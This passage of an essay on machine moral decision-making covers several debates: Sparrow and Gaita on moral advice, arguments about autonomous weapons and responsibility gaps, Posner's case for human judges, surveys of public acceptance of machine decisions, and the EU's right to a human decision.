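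The explanation comes from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. Anyone good at arithmetic could do Brian's calculation for him, but a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person. Sparrow means that Adam can't hand over responsibility for the choice, and that how he thinks about it, whether compassionately or sentimentally, is part of what he gets right or wrong. He doesn't mean that whatever Adam chooses is right for Adam.

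Gaita's view also applies to advice. A friend who once had to make the same decision about her mother might tell Adam that he will never be certain, and he would have reason to listen. The same sentence would be banal printed on a tea towel. Sparrow argues that moral advice gets some of its force from the adviser's life, and from the face and voice that show whether she means it. A machine has no such life, so he thinks it can be neither wise nor foolish, and can advise people only in the way a book can.

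But a book can help. Sparrow accepts that an explanation of a moral theory is equally good whoever gives it. The same seems true of a good question. If Adam has forgotten to ask what Zack himself would have wanted, it doesn't matter whether a friend or an app reminds him. Faces and voices can also mislead. A warm, confident man may seem wiser than he is, and a gentle voice can win a defendant sympathy he hasn't earned.

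Adam's position also differs from the surgeon's. Patients don't want their chance of a kidney to depend on which surgeon is on duty, so hospitals try to make decisions that any competent surgeon could make in a colleague's place. Such decisions are impersonal in much the same way as Brian's calculation. Sparrow could answer that a surgeon who turns a patient down should still feel how serious that decision is. Many patients would appreciate that, but they would probably care more about whether the decision was fair.

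The philosopher Damon Horowitz thinks it would be undignified to use machines as ethical proxies out of convenience, according to Ethical Systems' *The Case Against A.I. Controlling Our Moral Compass*. This seems a fair criticism of Adam, but it is less fair to a hospital that uses a program because its surgeons favour some patients over others.

Sparrow's conclusion does not entirely rule out using such a program. He accepts that machines' choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect. But he denies that the machines themselves do ethics, and says their designers or users will be responsible for what the machines do. He thinks this may be a strong reason not to use a machine when the stakes are high enough.

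### The indifferent soldier

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who argued that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of principles, have a second argument that doesn't depend on the first:

1. Anyone who makes life-and-death decisions ought to make them for the right reasons.
2. A machine can't act for moral reasons at all.
3. So there is something wrong with letting a machine make such decisions, even if it makes them as well as a person would.

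Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes the three philosophers' main example. A sociopath joins the army of a country that is defending itself against an invasion. He doesn't enjoy hurting people, but he doesn't see their suffering as a reason against doing anything. He kills many enemy soldiers and obeys the rules about sparing civilians and using proportionate force, though not because he cares about anyone. The philosophers argue that if sending him to war is troubling, sending a machine should be just as troubling.

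They also borrow an example from everyday life. Giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, but giving her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. This shows that motives affect what we think of the giver, but not that they affect whether he should have given her the flowers. John Stuart Mill thought that a man who saves someone from drowning does the right thing even if he only hopes for a reward, though we think less of him for it. On Mill's view, there is nothing wrong with a machine's right decision, though the machine deserves no credit for it.

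Dombrovszki replies that driverless cars will sometimes have to make life-and-death decisions too, yet most people welcome the cars. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had already answered this objection by saying that such decisions are rare for a car and aren't its purpose. Dombrovszki also suggests that in an army it may be enough for the commanders to have the right intentions, since soldiers follow their orders. That answer is incomplete, because a commander who sends out a weapon to defend her country isn't there when it has to decide whether the man behind the wall is a soldier or a farmer.

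A hospital's reasons can apply more directly to each patient. If its committee puts urgent cases first because those patients have the least time, and a program following that rule puts a dying woman first, then the committee's good reason explains why she got the kidney. This works less well for a language model, whose answer may not depend on any reason its designers had.

The argument also compares the machine with a person who has good motives. A real person may have bad ones, like the angry soldiers in the survey Arkin cited. A machine can't act out of kindness or revenge. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* considers another argument for such weapons, that they could preserve human life. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, calls the case against them unsound.

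Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think other considerations could outweigh their argument, for instance if the weapons made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. Purves and Jenkins, writing later with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics of autonomous weapons have had difficulty explaining why it should make a significant moral difference whether a machine or a person kills a soldier.

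The person affected by a decision may well care more about the result than about how it was made. A defendant would surely rather have an indifferent machine release him correctly than a conscientious judge jail him by mistake.

### Someone to blame

A defendant who goes to jail by mistake may want to know who is responsible. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, bases her objection on this question of responsibility and doesn't claim that computers would decide worse than people. She distinguishes original decisions, such as writing the rules of a sport, from derivative ones, such as a referee's calls, which only apply the rules. She argues that computers may make derivative decisions but only people should make original ones.

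Her example is a nurse in an emergency department who sorts patients by the hospital's guidelines. The guidelines classify a young woman with chest pain as low risk, so he puts her near the back of the queue, and she has a heart attack while she waits. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible, because the nurse did his job correctly. They would be just as responsible if a computer had sorted the patients. But if a computer had written the guidelines, there would be nobody to hold responsible.

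Alrawashdeh follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson in treating blame as a matter of attitudes such as resentment. It makes sense to resent a man who punches you, but not a cat that bites you. She thinks a computer will be more like the cat unless someone builds one that is conscious and can feel pain, because otherwise it can't understand what is bad about killing or torture. If computers made more of the original decisions, people would have fewer chances to confront the person who wronged them, and confronting that person can be an important part of coming to terms with what happened.

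Her argument permits some machine decisions. She counts judges' rulings as derivative, and the decisions of a kidney program would be derivative too if a committee chose its weights. Programs that learn are harder to classify. If a program inferred its weights from surgeons' past choices, perhaps nobody decided that a year of life is worth 1.5 points of waiting. The hospital could solve this by examining the weights and formally adopting them, so that patients know whom to blame. It can't do the same with a language model, which has no short list of weights to adopt, but it can still take responsibility for choosing to use the model.

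In the debate about weapons, the same problem is called the "responsibility gap". As Dombrovszki explains, Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon wrongly destroyed a village, nobody could fairly be blamed. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, its programmers couldn't have predicted what it would learn to do, and the commander would have known even less than they did.

Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, replies that our moral understanding of war is good enough to determine who is to blame. For example, a commander who sends out a weapon knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour might be blameworthy for doing so, even if she couldn't have foreseen what would happen to a particular village. Sparrow's later view, that designers or users become responsible, seems closer to this than to his earlier one. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, go further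 and deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests building military robots that respond appropriately when people blame them. That might make the robots easier to correct, but it would hardly satisfy a survivor who wants somebody to understand what she has lost.

Accountability also has to be weighed against other things that matter. Suppose human judges would wrongly jail 20 of every 1,000 defendants, and a machine would wrongly jail only 10. Before anyone knows who will be wrongly jailed, every defendant has a good reason to prefer the machine, even if its victims would have nobody to resent. Alrawashdeh says we shouldn't sacrifice responsibility "for the sake of efficiency", but the machine in this example offers more than efficiency, because it would spare ten people from being wrongly jailed.

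### Posner's case for human judges

The law professor Eric Posner wants to keep human judges, even though his experiments with Saran found that language models followed the law more closely than judges did. He explained why in a lecture on April 16, 2026. He also mentioned surveys suggesting that most federal judges already use AI tools in some way, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* One appellate judge had asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

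Posner's first worry is that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its decision. But he also thinks that judges justify their decisions differently from how they make them, so they have the same fault. A model is at least easier to check. Suppose it rejects an appeal, citing a missed deadline. A tester can change the date so that the appeal arrives on time, and if the model still rejects it, the deadline can't have been the whole explanation.

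He also points out that models learn from the "official story" in written opinions, which leaves out judges' underlying motives. This is a weakness if judges quietly bend a rule to avoid a cruel result, because the model will miss something valuable, but it is an advantage if they quietly favour defendants they like.

Courts also belong to a hierarchy and respond to political and social pressure, and Posner thinks such a complex institution would be difficult to replicate artificially. People hope a machine would escape some of that pressure. The hierarchy is more useful because a higher court can correct a lower one, though human judges could still hear appeals from a machine's rulings. Posner thinks AI could spread first in private arbitration, where the American Arbitration Association has developed a system.

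Finally, he wants a person to decide close calls, to "flip the coin so we can argue about it." When the arguments on both sides are equally good, a model's choice may be no worse than a judge's, but a judge has taken a side and can be expected to defend it. People can also argue with a language model, but if it changes its answer, it may only be reacting to how they phrased the question.

Close cases are also the most likely to be decided by a defendant's charm. A court could reduce that risk by giving them to several judges and requiring each to write down her reasons before hearing the others.

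### What people will accept

Most people seem to share the preference for a human decider. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies with online participants from the United States and Canada. In most of them, participants rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for a person or a machine to make a decision.

| Decision | Person | Machine |
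|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

Participants rated the machine lower even when the child recovered, so they weren't simply assuming that it would make bad decisions. The two surgery studies described the machine differently, so comparing them doesn't show how much the outcome mattered. People seem to object partly because they think machines lack minds. In the parole study, participants rated a supercomputer's capacity to feel at an average of 1.20 out of 5. But when Bigman and Gray gave a medical computer an expressive voice and had it claim to have emotions, people didn't find its decisions significantly more acceptable.

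Better results persuaded more people to choose the machine, at least when they could compare its results with a doctor's. When a doctor and a machine both succeeded 75% of the time, only 7% of participants chose the machine to decide about the surgery. When the machine's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the machine. This supports the idea that patients care more about a good result than about the decider's inner life, although more than a quarter still preferred a doctor who would fail five times as often.

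The preference depended on seeing the two side by side. When each participant rated only one decider, a higher success rate made no significant difference. In another study, 64 of 100 participants wanted the doctor to decide with the machine's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone, and 4 wanted the machine alone.

Participants in these studies were judging imaginary machines, but people often like what real language models write about moral questions. In a study led by Danica Dillion, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the advice in *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

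It may matter whether people know if a person or a machine wrote what they are reading. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios, most of them moral dilemmas, from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5, now an old model. New participants then earned a small bonus each time they correctly guessed whether a person or a machine had written an answer. They were right 64% of the time when the machine's answers came from the earlier version and 71% when they came from the later one.

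In dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others, participants agreed more with the later version than with the human writers. Yet across the whole study, they agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whether or not they did. Shortening the earlier version's answers and adding typos made them harder to identify as machine-written, but didn't remove this difference.

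Neither result is easy to interpret. The later version was less willing than the human writers to endorse direct harm, and the measure of agreement covered both verdicts and reasoning, so participants may have liked its verdicts rather than its reasoning. They also had to guess the source, so some may have disliked an answer first and then concluded that a machine had written it.

### Why approval is not evidence of impartiality

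High ratings don't show that a machine's advice is unbiased, because someone who reads one piece of advice can't tell whether it would have been different for a man instead of a woman.

People who rate advice may also share the bias they are supposed to detect. If most of them think that harm by silence hardly counts, they will prefer a model that agrees with them to one that treats silence and action alike. Style can affect ratings too. Garcia and colleagues found that words such as "lives" and "save" tended to appear in answers participants rejected, and "murder" in answers they accepted. Training a model to get high ratings might therefore make it write "murder" more often without making its verdicts any fairer.

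Low ratings are also poor evidence that a machine is biased. If people reject an answer only because they think a machine wrote it, they are failing an invariance test themselves. The source of an answer can't affect whether a particular patient should have got the kidney, although Sparrow might defend these people, since he thinks the source of moral advice matters.

Approval still matters for other reasons. A hospital needs people to donate organs, and it could lose donors who distrust how it allocates those organs, even if the method is fair.

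### The right to a human decision

Some laws already give people a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, as it took effect in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the person must still be able to give her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

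In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a bank to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Posner expects judges to depend more and more on AI without always admitting it. That would create a similar problem, because the parties could argue with the judge, but the decision might have come from the AI.

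The right to a human decision doesn't guarantee a better one. In the American city where judges could override a pretrial algorithm, most made worse decisions when they did. A reviewer who looks at the same file as the program will often add little except noise. She is more likely to help if the person affected can tell her something the file leaves out. For example, the patient who missed her dialysis appointments could tell a reviewer that her father had been dying.
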